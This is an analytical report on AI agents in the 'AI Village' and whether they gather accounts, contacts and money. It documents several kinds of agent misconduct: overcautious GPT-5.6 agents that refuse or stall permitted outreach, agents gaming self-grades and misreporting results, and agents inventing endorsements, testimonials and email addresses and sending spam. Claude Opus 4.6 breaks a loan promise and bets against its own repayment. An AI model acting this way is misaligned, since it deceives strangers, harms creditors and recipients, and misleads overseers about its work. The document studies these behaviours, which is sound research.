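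Binksmith has suggested giving agents enough computing time to run for a few hours a day and letting them buy more with whatever they earned, which would give them a real use for savings. An agent's balance would then show whether it kept accumulating money after buying all the hours it could use. The drawback is that an agent paying to keep running is back in something like a survival story, and its prompt would need careful wording to avoid telling it to stay alive.

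## Accounts, followers and contacts outside the Village

The agents had no bank accounts, but they had email addresses and web browsers, which are enough to join a social network, collect followers and write to strangers. Accounts, followers and contacts would help with almost any goal. Unlike the charity donations, they also stayed with the agent that obtained them, so an agent inclined to gather more than it needed had a chance to do so.

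### The accounts they opened

Staff set up each agent's Google and GitHub accounts, and the agents opened the others, mostly for an obvious purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet created a Twitter account to post updates in the first week of the 2025 fundraiser, Binksmith reported. When staff told every agent to start a blog that November, seven published a first post on Substack by that evening, according to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used accounts labelled as bots on the Effective Altruism Forum to publicise the second fundraiser.

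The agents hold fewer accounts than they tried to open, because many sites turned them away. Tekofsky recounts that Reddit suspended o1 during the first fundraiser and that the Claude models declined to tick the box marked "I am not a robot". Their refusal is mild evidence that there were things they wouldn't do to get an account, though their developers may simply have trained them to leave such checks alone. In autumn 2025, CAPTCHAs hampered the agents' search for experiment participants, and the agents had to abandon a Reddit campaign for an anti-poverty tool.

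Two cases come closer to agents having accounts without an assigned goal. In June 2025, during a holiday when the staff had set no task, Gemini 2.5 Pro was using Twitter to look for technical support. AI Digest records that it accidentally tweeted its own password and Twitter suspended it. The agent had a use for the account, and publishing the password was the opposite of hoarding access.

In the other case, on the third day of the blogging goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 led a campaign to comment on other people's data-analytics blogs. The agents signed up to one platform after another and posted the same anecdote, about a dashboard that showed one visitor when there had been 121. They counted 50 placements. The staff had asked them to respond to other bloggers and join "a scene", so the accounts served the goal, but repeating one story on 50 blogs is closer to advertising than to conversation.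 Each sign-up also left the agent with continuing access to the platform.

AI Digest's summaries describe no account that an agent opened without some use in mind. But an unused sign-up is the kind of event a summary would leave out, so a search of the logs would be stronger evidence.

### Four small audiences

| Audience | Size | What the agents were aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Twitter followers | 177 after three weeks, hundreds eventually | Donations to charity |
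| Guests at the park event, June 2025 | 23 | 100 guests |
| Participants in an experiment, September 2025 | 39 | 126 participants |
| Claude Opus 4.5's Substack subscribers | 98 after a week | "Establish an audience" |

The figure of 177 followers comes from the memory file of another agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AI Digest publishes. A year later, GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on the same site. Tekofsky attributes the gap partly to a difference in character between the model families, but the advantages that brought in more donations in 2025 probably brought in followers too.

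The event took place in Dolores Park in San Francisco, where guests heard the agents' interactive story. The experiment was meant to test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it, but the agents never built the different versions they had planned to compare, so the 39 responses couldn't be used to test this. Tekofsky explains that staff also had to step in because the agents were about to mislead participants about payment and ethics board approval.

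Both of these audiences were less than a third of the target, so they can't be excess gathering in any simple sense. Adding the four figures together would not give a reliable count of people, because the same fan of the Village could have followed the Twitter account, come to the park, filled in the questionnaire and subscribed to the blog.

Claude Opus 4.5's blog gained 98 subscribers in a week during the blogging goal, but only eight more in the longer period before Tekofsky wrote the review of 2025, even though the agents had since published predictions about AI for their followers as part of another goal. The total of 106 reveals little, because most subscribers stay by default, but the slower growth suggests that the agent had stopped trying to attract new ones.

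### Three hundred emails

The agents' largest effort to reach strangers began in October 2025, when the staff told them to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that helps people check which benefits they qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. In November, the goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle. The agents made a version of the New York Times game Connections and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

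Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails over two weeks. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had invented most of the addresses. An agent that wanted a lasting list of contacts would have had a reason to find real addresses and notice which messages bounced, but these agents behaved more as if their task were to produce emails.

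Most of the emails also contained false claims, many of which served to make the agents' work look more popular than it was.

### How a rejection became an endorsement

One charity, Heifer International, replied to the emails about the benefits tool. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each heard from a different representative, and both replies were explicit rejections.

Opus 4.1 correctly understood the reply it received. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer must have read and reviewed the tool because it had answered. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that the charity had declined but had "validated" their work, and that this counted as "social proof". No other agent challenged this, including Opus 4.1, which had a rejection from the same charity in its inbox. Kozobarich adds that the supposed validation went into memory as something to include in all future outreach.

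Over dozens of emails, the claim grew:

| Agent | What it told outsiders about Heifer International |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | It found the tool valuable, and a senior director had tested it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It had fully adopted the tool, and one or two other charities were joining |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It had praised the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | It had validated the tool and was deploying it globally |

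Kozobarich found that, by the end, prospective users were being told that Heifer's teams were using it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people and had cut manual screening time by 90%.

Tekofsky found both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim of social proof in Opus 4.1's memory file, with nothing connecting them, and calls this doublethink. A less psychological explanation is that the scaffold gave the model both notes without requiring it to reconcile them, and the model used the endorsement rather than the rejection because it was writing a promotional email.

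The memory file can't be the whole cause, because the puzzle-game emails also came to include false claims, with no misleading note behind them. The emails were usually accurate at first, and the false claims appeared after five to ten messages. Haiku 4.5 wrote that "major healthcare organizations nationwide" were using the game. Opus 4.1 wrote that teachers used it as a warm-up, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied testimonials from teachers who didn't exist. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up engagement figures, it wrote in its visible reasoning only that growth metrics would "demonstrate relevance". Real pitches often contain such figures, and a model that has learned the form of a pitch can invent them when it has none.

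The drift also makes it hard to compare models. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful, and Tekofsky half-jokingly names it the most honest agent in the Village. But the Claude agents only began to make false claims at about their seventh email. GPT-5 also sent only seven, and those contained invented endorsements, so comparing Gemini with GPT-5 gives better evidence of a difference between agents than comparing Gemini with Claude.

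A false endorsement borrows another organisation's authority, so it is more relevant to the agents' influence than an ordinary mistake. If the emails had worked, the agents would have gained users and partners by using a charity's name. Nobody had told them to claim partners in pursuit of their assigned goal, reducing poverty.

### Stated intentions to fabricate

When Tekofsky wrote about these emails in November 2025, the staff had not seen an agent state in its reasoning that it would make something up and then do so. The false claims prompted them to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning. They found 64 such cases, in which agents reported fake web addresses or actions they had never taken.

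That is about one summary in 1,700, but the rate among steps where an agent could have lied must be higher, because most steps in the Village involve clicking, typing or waiting and give it no occasion to lie. The review also counted only stated intentions, so the email about Heifer's senior director would not qualify if the model wrote it without stating an intention to lie. Judging by the emails, self-serving falsehoods without any stated intention seem to have been far more common.

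The staff had watched 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and missed all 64 cases until they searched for them. They may have missed other behavior in the Village too, so their reports that they haven't seen agents hoard something call for caution unless somebody has looked for it.

### Christmas thank-you notes

On 22 December 2025, the staff gave ten agents the holiday goal of doing "random acts of kindness". According to the kickoff message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents were to do as many acts as possible for a variety of people, and an act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

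Several agents settled on thank-you emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 on the first day and 31 on the second, while Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11 and then 12. They developed a strict procedure, "Law M", for verifying each email. The agent had to see Gmail's "Message sent" notice and check that the Sent folder had gained one message. By Christmas Day, the tally was 157 verified acts.

The procedure checked only that an email had been sent, but the goal required that someone had welcomed it. AI Digest's summary mentions one confirmed positive response, from the owner of a chair-caning business in Canada, so under the staff's own rule the score was closer to 1 than to 157.

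The agents had also become much better at finding people's email addresses. Opus 4.5 discovered that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub reveals its author's email address, even if the author's profile hides it. In October, the agents' emails had not reached most of the intended recipients because the agents had made up the addresses. By December, their emails were reaching some of the best-known people in computing.

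One recipient was Rob Pike, who co-created the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the Village's public logs. Opus 4.5 found Pike's address through the ".patch" trick, ran out of session time twice while typing, and sent the message about six minutes after it first logged the address. It recorded "Act #3 COMPLETE" and began looking for a fourth recipient. Pike wrote in a posted response, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry."

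Others also complained. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied only "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov asked Opus 4.5 to tell the whole Village that spamming people isn't kindness, and to confirm that it had done so. Rich Hickey, who created the language Clojure, published a sarcastic letter of thanks, *Thanks AI!*, after hearing from Haiku 4.5.

Willison objected to AI Digest letting the agents write to people who had nothing to do with the experiment without a human checking first. He thought AI Digest had worried about the wrong problem when its November article focused on errors in the agents' emails, since models will obviously make errors. Binksmith replied that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, and conceded that the staff should probably have acted during the poverty goal.

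### The approval rule and what it hides

On 26 December, the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and added the instruction to their prompts. The agents stopped and began preparing contributions to open-source projects. When Binksmith also ruled out uninvited comments and code contributions on GitHub, they stopped again and spent much of the day writing a guide to kindness based on consent. A member of the public who had already been in touch then suggested a website where people could ask for help. The agents built a prototype, requested permission to launch it and waited.

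This is some of the better evidence on what the agents wanted, because they could easily have got round the ban. As Willison points out, an agent with a browser could register for free webmail elsewhere, so the staff could not have prevented outreach just by closing its Google account. The accounts of that day describe no agent trying this, but they cover only one day, when Binksmith was present and the complaints were recent.

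The staff later replaced the ban with a tool for requesting approval. Before contacting a person or posting on a website meant for people, an agent has to submit the recipient and the text, and the staff accept or refuse. According to Binksmith, the criterion is whether the message would provide "substantial value to the human recipient". The staff chose it because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. Agents don't need approval to contact outside AIs or to reply to anyone who has written to them first.

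The rule is sensible, but it makes the later record much harder to interpret. If agents wrote to fewer strangers in 2026, the newer models may have been more considerate, staff may have refused their requests, or the agents may have stopped asking. Staff also let through only the messages they judged worthwhile, so the sent messages make the agents' judgement look better than it was. The number of requests, including refused ones, would better show how much contact the agents sought.

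The rule may also affect accounts. Kozobarich observed that during the 2026 fundraiser the agents were hesitant to create social media accounts, even though these would clearly have helped. An agent that liked having accounts would be expected to ask for them, but it might hold back if it had learned from its prompt and memory file that public posting gets the Village into trouble.

### A move to sites for agents

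By then, other places had opened where the rule did not apply. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, launched in late January 2026. *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) describes it as built on OpenClaw, a program that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. Zhang, Mei and colleagues counted 27,269 agents, 137,000 posts and 345,000 comments over nine days. People can't post there directly, but they can tell their agents what to post. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, told Fortune (2026) that the content was probably a mix of human writing, AI writing and AI writing steered by a person.

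In March 2026, the staff gave the Village agents a week to meet AI agents elsewhere. According to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026), the agents opened more than 20 requests for contact within half an hour, although some of the requests they reported did not exist. By the end of the week, they had talked with at least 15 outside agents and had accounts on eight or more platforms. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost the key to an account it needed for the week's goal and spent a long time trying to recover it.

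That week the agents also reached beyond other AIs by writing a comment on a framework for AI identity by NIST, the US standards agency. Quarantined emails and website errors blocked their attempts to submit it, but an outside Claude agent and its human companion helped them get it through. Influencing government policy was not part of the goal they had been given. Anyone can submit a public comment, and a single comment usually has little effect, so the agents gained very little influence, but they did use a new contact to do something they couldn't do alone.

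Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the second fundraiser on ClawPrint, a blogging site that had 37 writers and 3,366 posts, and wrote nearly all of the site's comments. Opus's comments averaged 56 per post, and their total was more than half the number that all of Moltbook's agents had written in those nine days.

The remaining 190 comments suggest that this was not a bid to dominate a community, since hardly anyone was answering. An agent that cared about having an audience would have had good reason to go elsewhere, and a handful of human readers would have helped the campaign more. Opus gathered very little with the huge amount of text it produced. Opus 4.6's own diagnosis, in a passage that Kozobarich quotes, was that "the hardest skill for an agent is stopping."

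Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed that Village agents were talking to themselves in circles on such sites and made a note to avoid certain threads. When it later compressed its memory, the note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". As with Heifer, the compression greatly exaggerated a modest observation, but this time the distortion reduced the agent's contact with others.

### Agents that reached out less than asked

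In July 2026, the staff added three versions of GPT-5.6 to the Village and gave each a quantity to maximise. Two of these quantities were direct measures of reach, and both agents assigned them did much less than they could have attempted.

GPT-5.6 Luna had to maximise the number and quality of its relationships with agents outside the Village. With staff approval, it posted one polite message to each of six projects. None replied, and it never followed up, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Luna*. It declined to join a chatroom for AIs because the site had no stated terms and no way to withdraw a post. It asked eight questions about a Discord bot, including who would hold the access token, before deciding against it. For months, it answered automatic nudges about idling by saying that it was respecting a "consent boundary".

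GPT-5.6 Terra had to maximise views on a YouTube channel. It opened the channel and posted a short video, then decided against regular uploads, engagement tricks, and outreach to anyone who hadn't opted in. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Terra* reports that Binksmith asked Terra about pausing 95% of the time. Terra agreed that pauses should be temporary but then resumed pausing. When the goal ended in November, Terra wrote that it had not shown that refusing to chase views served the goal any better.

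The third agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a trading goal and needed no audience, but it also imposed many rules on itself. AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol* quotes the agent's admission that its own controls had "compounded into goal-defeating paralysis". After criticism from Binksmith and a member of the public, Sol dropped the worst of these controls the same afternoon, and the change lasted. Luna and Terra received similar criticism but barely changed. Sol could act on the criticism without contacting anyone, whereas Luna and Terra would have had to approach people or seek viewers, so their caution may have been specifically about bothering others.

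The staff's rule probably started this caution, since every agent's prompt restricts contact with people. But the rule can't fully explain the caution, because agents need no approval to contact AIs, and uploading more videos to a channel would have bothered nobody. The shared model family and memory are also likely contributors. In December 2026, when Luna had a new goal of maximising its own joy, its memory file still contained the instruction "Remain silent unless a fresh, bounded request explicitly names GPT-5.6 Luna."

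These agents do not fit any simple version of the claim that capable systems will gather whatever helps their goals. Luna had a very clear reason to collect contacts. Its behaviour is closer to Thorstad's picture of an agent that passes up something useful because it conflicts with another concern, though Luna took that concern so far that it hardly pursued the goal at all.

### Reach for its own sake, or bad judgement?

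Staff messages prompted nearly all of the outreach. Staff asked the agents to create a popular game, build an audience, perform as many acts of kindness as possible and talk with outside agents. The answers to the first and fourth questions of the test therefore explain why the agents sought people out, but not why they did it so badly.

The agents took less care over contacts than we would expect if they wanted them. They invented addresses and, in the reports of these campaigns, rarely tried to build on the contacts they had. During the kindness goal, GPT-5.2 thanked The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing, in an email with "no reply needed" in its subject line. By discouraging a reply, GPT-5.2 gave up both the confirmation that the goal required and any chance of an acquaintance. Poor judgement easily explains this. The agents replaced a goal that was hard to measure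 with a count of emails sent, and pursued the count without considering what the recipients would think.

The weeks without an assigned goal support the same conclusion. In August 2025, the agents played games and wrote up supposed software bugs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished an eight-article newsletter. In October, they chose projects such as generative art, news digests and a bot that fetched NASA pictures. Some of this work was meant for readers, but none of AI Digest's summaries of those weeks describes a drive for followers.

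The main exception came in May 2025, between the first fundraiser and the next holiday, when the agents began planning a project they called "One-Million-Reach". None of their goals at the time required reaching a million people. They had just spent 38 days trying to publicise a campaign, their memory files were full of it, and viewers could still suggest ideas in the chat, so the plan most likely came from a habit carried over from the fundraiser. Within days, the agents had moved on to writing a 160-sentence science-fiction story and planning a party for 100.

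## Agents told to maximise a number, and the unpaid Manifold loan

GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, which did little to pursue contacts and views, joined a larger experiment late. On 6 July 2026, the staff gave each of 22 agents a different thing to maximise, and mostly left them alone until 6 November. Village goals usually last one to three weeks, according to Kozobarich, so the agents had far longer to settle into habits. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had to maximise its play money on a prediction-market site. It borrowed ten times its starting balance, promised to repay the loan, and then refused.

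### Twenty-two agents, twenty-two goals

Some assignments, such as merchandise sales, came with an obvious count, but for others, such as AI wellbeing, the agents had to find something to count. Claude Opus 4.8 had to maximise the "goal-achievement of all other agents", so it built a hub for their projects and published the chapters that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. The totals below come from AI Digest's summary of the goal, which a language model wrote.

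| Agent | What it worked on | Total by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Animal welfare | 122,729 web pages |
| GLM-5.2 | AI wellbeing | 81,364 "patterns" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (joined in September) | A ledger of "jobs" | More than 54,000 jobs |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 | Fiction and poetry | 3,783 chapters of one serial, more than 4,600 poems |
| Claude Opus 5 | Disproving mathematical conjectures | About 480 disproofs |

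Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 1,360 pages per weekday of the goal, so it presumably generated most of them in bulk. A page about animal welfare helps animals only if somebody reads it and acts on it, and a page count measures neither. During the kindness goal, the agents had likewise counted the emails they sent rather than the emails' effect.

Opus 5's total means more because anyone could check its results. The agent began with a daily word game, but a staff member soon moved it to mathematics, and by that evening it had disproved seven conjectures. Many of its targets came from Graffiti and similar programs, which generate conjectures about networks automatically, so it was unlikely to run out of them. But one counterexample disproves a conjecture, and Opus 5 published scripts for checking its counterexamples. Other agents ran the scripts, and a few read the code and found errors that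 running it had not revealed. By the last day, Opus 5 had retracted 15 results.

### What counted as a point

The operators found that many agents spent time reasoning about how to adjust the scoring or the measure. They don't give a total in hours, but the record for that goal contains plenty of examples.

DeepSeek-V3.2, which was supposed to build relationships with outside agents, graded its own progress. In September it gave itself 98.2. Opus 4.8 then discovered that seven comments DeepSeek had reported posting in its GitHub campaign had never appeared. One of DeepSeek's tools had been failing without an error message, which partly excuses the false report, but DeepSeek had made up the results. Its grade fell to about 30. In October it spent nearly seven hours trying to get a confirmation email that never came, then declared its goal "fully achieved" under a "process-as-proof methodology"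 that it had just invented.

Other totals turned out to be too high when GPT-5.6 Sol audited several agents after the goal ended, according to AI Digest's profile of GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 had marked 38 of its forecasts as correct, but 13 of them had already come true when it made them. Grok's figure of 7,599,000 "tips" was a label, not a count of anything.

Some agents adjusted their scores downwards. Opus 5 left its own visits out of the player count for its word game, and it marked some of its mathematical results "counts ZERO" because they only refined disproofs it had already claimed. The operators say it was unusual among the Village's agents in preferring goals where others could catch it out. In August, a staff member asked every agent to check whether its work served its goal, and several published corrections.

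An agent with a goal like "AI wellbeing" has to decide what to count, so spending time on this isn't necessarily a sign of cheating. The choice becomes suspicious when it keeps favouring the agent, or when the agent changes it after a bad week. The Manifold dispute can be seen as a disagreement about whether a debt belongs in the score.

### A loan staked on tennis

On Manifold, people bet play money called mana (Ṁ) on questions about the future. A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it isn't, so its price serves as an estimate of the probability of yes. If YES costs Ṁ0.40, a bet of Ṁ40 buys 100 shares, which will be worth either Ṁ100 or nothing. Until the question resolves, a trader can recover money only by selling the shares at their current price.

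AI Digest's profile of Claude Opus 4.6 gives the main figures for the loan, but a language model wrote that too. The detailed timeline comes from *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* by floomf2653, a viewer who had been following the Village for several days and who linked each step to the Village's recordings. Floomf2653 warns that the times are approximate, and the timeline also puts some events on 5 August that the linked recordings show happened on the 6th. AI Digest has published its own post, *The Ṁ5,000 Loan*, with a first-person subtitle about borrowing from a stranger and betting it all on tennis.

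Opus 4.6 started with Ṁ500, then accepted a loan of Ṁ5,000 from a Manifold user, whose offer Claude Opus 4.5 relayed. Opus 4.5's own goal concerned its Substack blog, where Manifold users could write to it. Opus 4.6 bet heavily on the tennis player Jannik Sinner, having hallucinated that he had won two Grand Slam titles. On 5 August, two days before the loan was due, it was still saying, "I absolutely intend to repay".

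By late morning on 6 August, Opus 4.5 had discovered its mistake. Its reasoning at about 11:51 am shows that it knew the deadline was the next day, that its money was tied up in shares, and that it might have to sell the Sinner shares at a loss. Around 1:55 pm, it wrote to three Manifold users about the sale and asked them to send money.

Almost immediately, somebody broke into Opus 4.6's Manifold account. The agent had left its access token in a file that other users could read, and the intruder moved out Ṁ1,765, most of the agent's available mana. The mana was back within 11 minutes. The intruder later turned out to be a "white hat", someone who exploits a weakness to expose it.

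At 2:24 pm, a Manifold user asked Opus 4.6, again through Opus 4.5, to send all its mana to the lender. Opus 4.6 refused to act on a relayed message and said the user could email it directly. This was a sensible precaution half an hour after a theft. But it did send the lender Ṁ100 that afternoon as a good-faith partial payment, so it had not yet decided against repaying.

### From spam to pressure

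GLM-5.2, the agent with the wellbeing goal, was by now watching the public page where Opus 4.6 received messages. It kept a numbered catalogue of threats to agents, in which Pattern 14 covered impersonation and attempts to manipulate them. At 3:16 pm, it told Opus 4.6 that a user's second request to pay the lender was instance 58 of Pattern 14. Eight minutes later, it concluded that there was a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warned the other agents not to relay further demands. The three parties were the lender, who had used the word "scam"; the user who had been passing on requests; and one other person.

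At 3:57 pm, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory file. "IGNORE ALL SPAM" became "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign".

Messages kept arriving through the evening and into the next day. Manifold requires users to pay the recipient at least Ṁ10 with each message, and dozens of them did so to tell Opus 4.6 to honour the loan. One user sent Ṁ5,000 and asked Opus 4.6 to use it to repay the lender. AI Digest's summary called these payments "spontaneous community donations", and three agents who drafted a blog post about the affair described them in similar terms. Floomf2653 objects that the users were applying pressure, however well meant, and the messages attached to the payments support this.

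According to the agents' draft, the balance had recovered to more than Ṁ5,800. Opus 4.6 put the amount due at Ṁ5,150, apparently including interest. If both figures are right, it could have repaid everything on the morning of the deadline and kept about Ṁ650, more than it started with.

At 12:07 pm on 7 August, it refused, writing that even if another user sent it the full amount, forwarding Ṁ5,150 "would gut my balance and directly contradict my goal". It also bet NO on a Manifold market about whether it would repay the loan.

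### Did the goal require keeping the money?

The simplest explanation is the one the agent gave, that it didn't repay the loan because the staff had told it to maximise mana and repaying would reduce its mana. On this reading, the fault lies with the instruction, which didn't cover promises or debts, and Opus 4.6 took it literally.

Whether repaying contradicts the goal depends on how one counts. Let C be the agent's cash, P the value of its shares and D what it owes. Its net worth is

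W = C + P − D

Repaying lowers both C and D by 5,150, so W stays the same. Repaying makes the agent poorer only if its score leaves out debt. But then the loan had already raised that score by Ṁ5,000 without any good trades, and the quickest way to maximise mana would be to keep borrowing and never repay. Opus 4.6 spoke of its "balance", which is C alone. The goal's wording, "maximize Manifold Mana", doesn't specify whether it should have used C or W.

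If another user sent the full Ṁ5,150 as offered and Opus 4.6 forwarded it, the agent's balance would end where it began. Forwarding the money could "gut" the balance only if Opus 4.6 already regarded the gift as its own.

Opus 4.6 has behaved similarly elsewhere. Inc. reports that the model, running a business in a year-long simulation, turned $500 into $8,017, partly by lying to suppliers and denying customers their refunds. This is independent evidence that it will keep other people's money when told to make a profit. But a simulated customer is a weaker test than a real lender, and in the Manifold case the model did treat the debt as binding for a while.

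The literal reading does not easily fit the timing. The instruction was the same on 5 August, when Opus 4.6 promised to repay, and at midday on 6 August, when it knew its bet had gone wrong and was thinking of selling at a loss to meet the deadline. Defaulting would also have saved it roughly the same amount at both points. Something other than the instruction must have changed its mind in the following 24 hours.

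A thorough maximiser would also have looked harder at the alternatives. Some users offered ways to profit from repaying, and one possible source of profit was the market on whether the agent would repay, because the agent controlled the answer. If YES had stood at 20%, the Ṁ650 left after repayment would have bought shares paying Ṁ3,250, a profit of Ṁ2,600, which is less than the debt. Repaying and betting on YES would have beaten defaulting only at a price below about 11%, and a large bet would have pushed the price up. Defaulting may well have been better for that week's balance, but a borrower that repays can borrow again, and Opus 4.6 had three more months of trading ahead. Floomf2653 found that the agent was no longer open to any such argument after the change to its memory.

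### A taste for wealth, or a mistake kept in memory?

The case is poor evidence on whether Opus 4.6 wanted mana for its own sake, because it had been told to maximise mana and so had a reason to seek more either way. To separate the two motives, someone would have to give it the same account and debt but a goal unrelated to mana, and see whether it still refused to repay.

The agent seems to have treated its mana more like a bettor than a miser. It finished the goal with Ṁ44.25 in cash and about 45 unresolved bets, so it had put nearly everything back at risk. An agent attached to its savings might have set some aside. But people who love money also gamble, and the agent's instructions gave it a reason to keep trading.

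There is a little evidence about what agents do with money when they are given no goal. In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues gave eleven agents a $5 credit card each and told them to spend it however they wished. Seven refused, and three gave the money to charity. The study is small and light-hearted, and an agent might refuse a free credit card because it suspects a test. Still, the results are some evidence against the idea that agents generally want money for its own sake.

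Floomf2653 proposes a different cause. In this explanation, Opus 4.6 meant to repay until the break-in, GLM-5.2 then presented the creditors as a threat, and the line written at 3:57 pm preserved that view. Because the line was an instruction to ignore all pressure from a "loan campaign", every reminder of the debt became a reason not to listen, whereas an instruction to ignore spam would have left room for a creditor with a fair claim. Each later session started with that line in the file, and the agent had no comparable note that the lender was in the right.

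The strongest support comes from Opus 4.5. On the morning of 7 August, it looked at its own earlier messages to a Manifold user, which passed on the request that Opus 4.6 pay the lender everything. It did not recognise them and suspected that somebody had impersonated it. Floomf2653 traces the confusion to Opus 4.5 never telling this user, as it had told two others, that Opus 4.6 refused to act on relayed requests, so the conversation ended with the request. By then the agents agreed that there was a pressure campaign, and this framing made Opus 4.5 see a message in its own name that took the creditors' side as an attack. GLM-5.2 accepted that Opus 4.5 had been impersonated and counted it as another instance of Pattern 14.

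The agents' separate goals may have made this worse. GLM-5.2 was looking for threats to the wellbeing of AIs, and a debt collector is easy to see as one. Opus 4.5 needed material for its blog and published a post presenting the refusal as a stand for autonomy. Neither agent's goal gave it a reason to side with the lender.

Some of the suspicion was reasonable. Someone had taken the agent's mana, and floomf2653 concedes that some of the messages were hostile. The timeline also shows only the order of events, not their cause. Opus 4.6 might have hardened its position after the break-in without GLM-5.2's influence. When it finally refused, it cited its goal and didn't mention pressure.

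The last point suggests that the literal and social readings each explain part of the refusal. The agent could have used its goal as an excuse all along, but the goal hadn't prevailed. Once the agent had classed its creditors as manipulators in its notes, its promise, which had been the main reason to repay, no longer counted, leaving the goal. This combined explanation fits the evidence better than any single reading, although it rests on one viewer's reconstruction of one case. A stricter test would start copies of Opus 4.6 from its memory file at midday on 6 August, give only some of them GLM-5.2's warnings, and vary whether the prompt told them to maximise mana.

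Opus 4.6 later wrote a harsh account of its own conduct. On a day set aside for reflection, it found the episode in the Village's history and wrote that it had promised to repay the loan, refused two days later, and bet against its own repayment for profit. In its profile of the model, AI Digest calls its self-audits unusually candid but notes that they tend to come after the fact. Such an admission is also easy for a model to write once it has no consequences.

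### The ledger that GPT-5.6 Sol kept

GPT-5.6 Sol joined the Village on 9 July and received the same goal within hours. A Manifold spectator offered it a loan too, which it declined.

Before previewing a trade, Sol wrote down base, conservative and pessimistic probabilities and froze them, so that it couldn't talk itself into a bet after seeing the price. It published a receipt for each trade in a public ledger. It preferred questions that an official statistic, a weather station or a poll would settle, and it compared Manifold's prices with those on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. An agent with these habits might have noticed that it was wrong about who had won a tennis tournament.

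They didn't prevent mistakes. Sol sold one position at a loss after comparing the wrong deadline, and left another market after realising it had misread the rules. But the ledger made mistakes easy to find. On the morning after the 3 November US elections, Sol reported an overnight gain of Ṁ87.76. Four minutes later it had checked all 558 of its bets and found 20 losing ones, worth Ṁ186, that were missing from Manifold's list of payouts. It restated the gain as a loss of about Ṁ98.

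By the end, Sol had a realised trading profit of Ṁ1,515.47, or somewhat under Ṁ3 per bet. It insisted that this figure was separate from its cash, its unresolved bets and any gifts. It also excluded the bonuses that Manifold pays to people who bet every day, which it labelled "funding, not profit". Opus 4.6 had spent part of its time on the goal building a program to place a daily bet and keep such a streak going. It judged that it had built a scheduler when it needed a record of its transactions.

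The two results can't be compared directly, because a realised profit is different from a cash balance and the value of Opus 4.6's 45 open bets is unknown. The agents' behaviour is easier to compare. Both had the same instruction and both were offered a loan, so the instruction alone can't explain what Opus 4.6 did. Sol kept debts, gifts and profits in separate columns, so neither taking out a loan nor repaying it would change the score.

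But Sol was never in Opus 4.6's position. It had no debt it could refuse to pay, and its profile records no intruder. It also turned down Substack relays and studies of its wellbeing, which kept it at a distance from the two agents most involved in the loan affair. Its isolation may have protected it as much as its bookkeeping did. Its self-imposed checks, which included 11-minute waits, also paralysed it until August, and it placed 16 trades on the afternoon it dropped the worst of them. A useful test would be to give a fresh copy of Opus 4.6 Sol's ledger and the same loan.

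### Impossible goals without a reward

Agents can accumulate mana, but the Village's staff have also set goals that no group of agents could complete, including reducing global poverty and reducing global suffering. The operators report that these goals haven't driven the agents to increasingly desperate methods, and that no agent exceeded its limits in pursuing them. They contrast this with a group of OpenAI agents that broke the limits of their assignments in the summer of 2026 while working on mostly impossible tasks.

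The operators hypothesise that the Village's agents have little reason to fear failure, because nobody rewards them for succeeding or selects them by their results, and the agents probably know this. They therefore don't enter what the operators call a "despair" state, which would push them towards breaking rules.

During the poverty goal, Claude agents told charities and prospective users that Heifer International had endorsed a tool it had rejected. The agents did go out of bounds if that includes making false claims to strangers, but the operators presumably mean something narrower, such as breaking into systems or evading restrictions. The loan is a further complication, because Opus 4.6 broke a promise and kept money meant for somebody else even though it had no reward to gain from a larger balance and could have pursued its goal honestly.

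The operators offer Gemini 2.5 Pro as evidence for their view. It struggles with easy and hard tasks alike, as if being a long-running agent were itself an impossible task, and they say that it fell into despair and that this led to misaligned behaviour. The example suggests that despair can lead to misbehaviour, which supports half of the hypothesis, but it weakens the other half because the agent reached despair in a setting that gives no rewards.

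Evidence from outside the Village supports this. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave agents office tasks with no reward for finishing, and the agents took shortcuts far more often when the official route was blocked. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of small businesses in a simulated economy, where many of the businesses went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses and how often, and that the solutions it chooses are often harmful, including activity on the dark web. These were test runs, presumably without any training on the results, so an obstacle or a loss seems to be enough to change behaviour, at least in some models.

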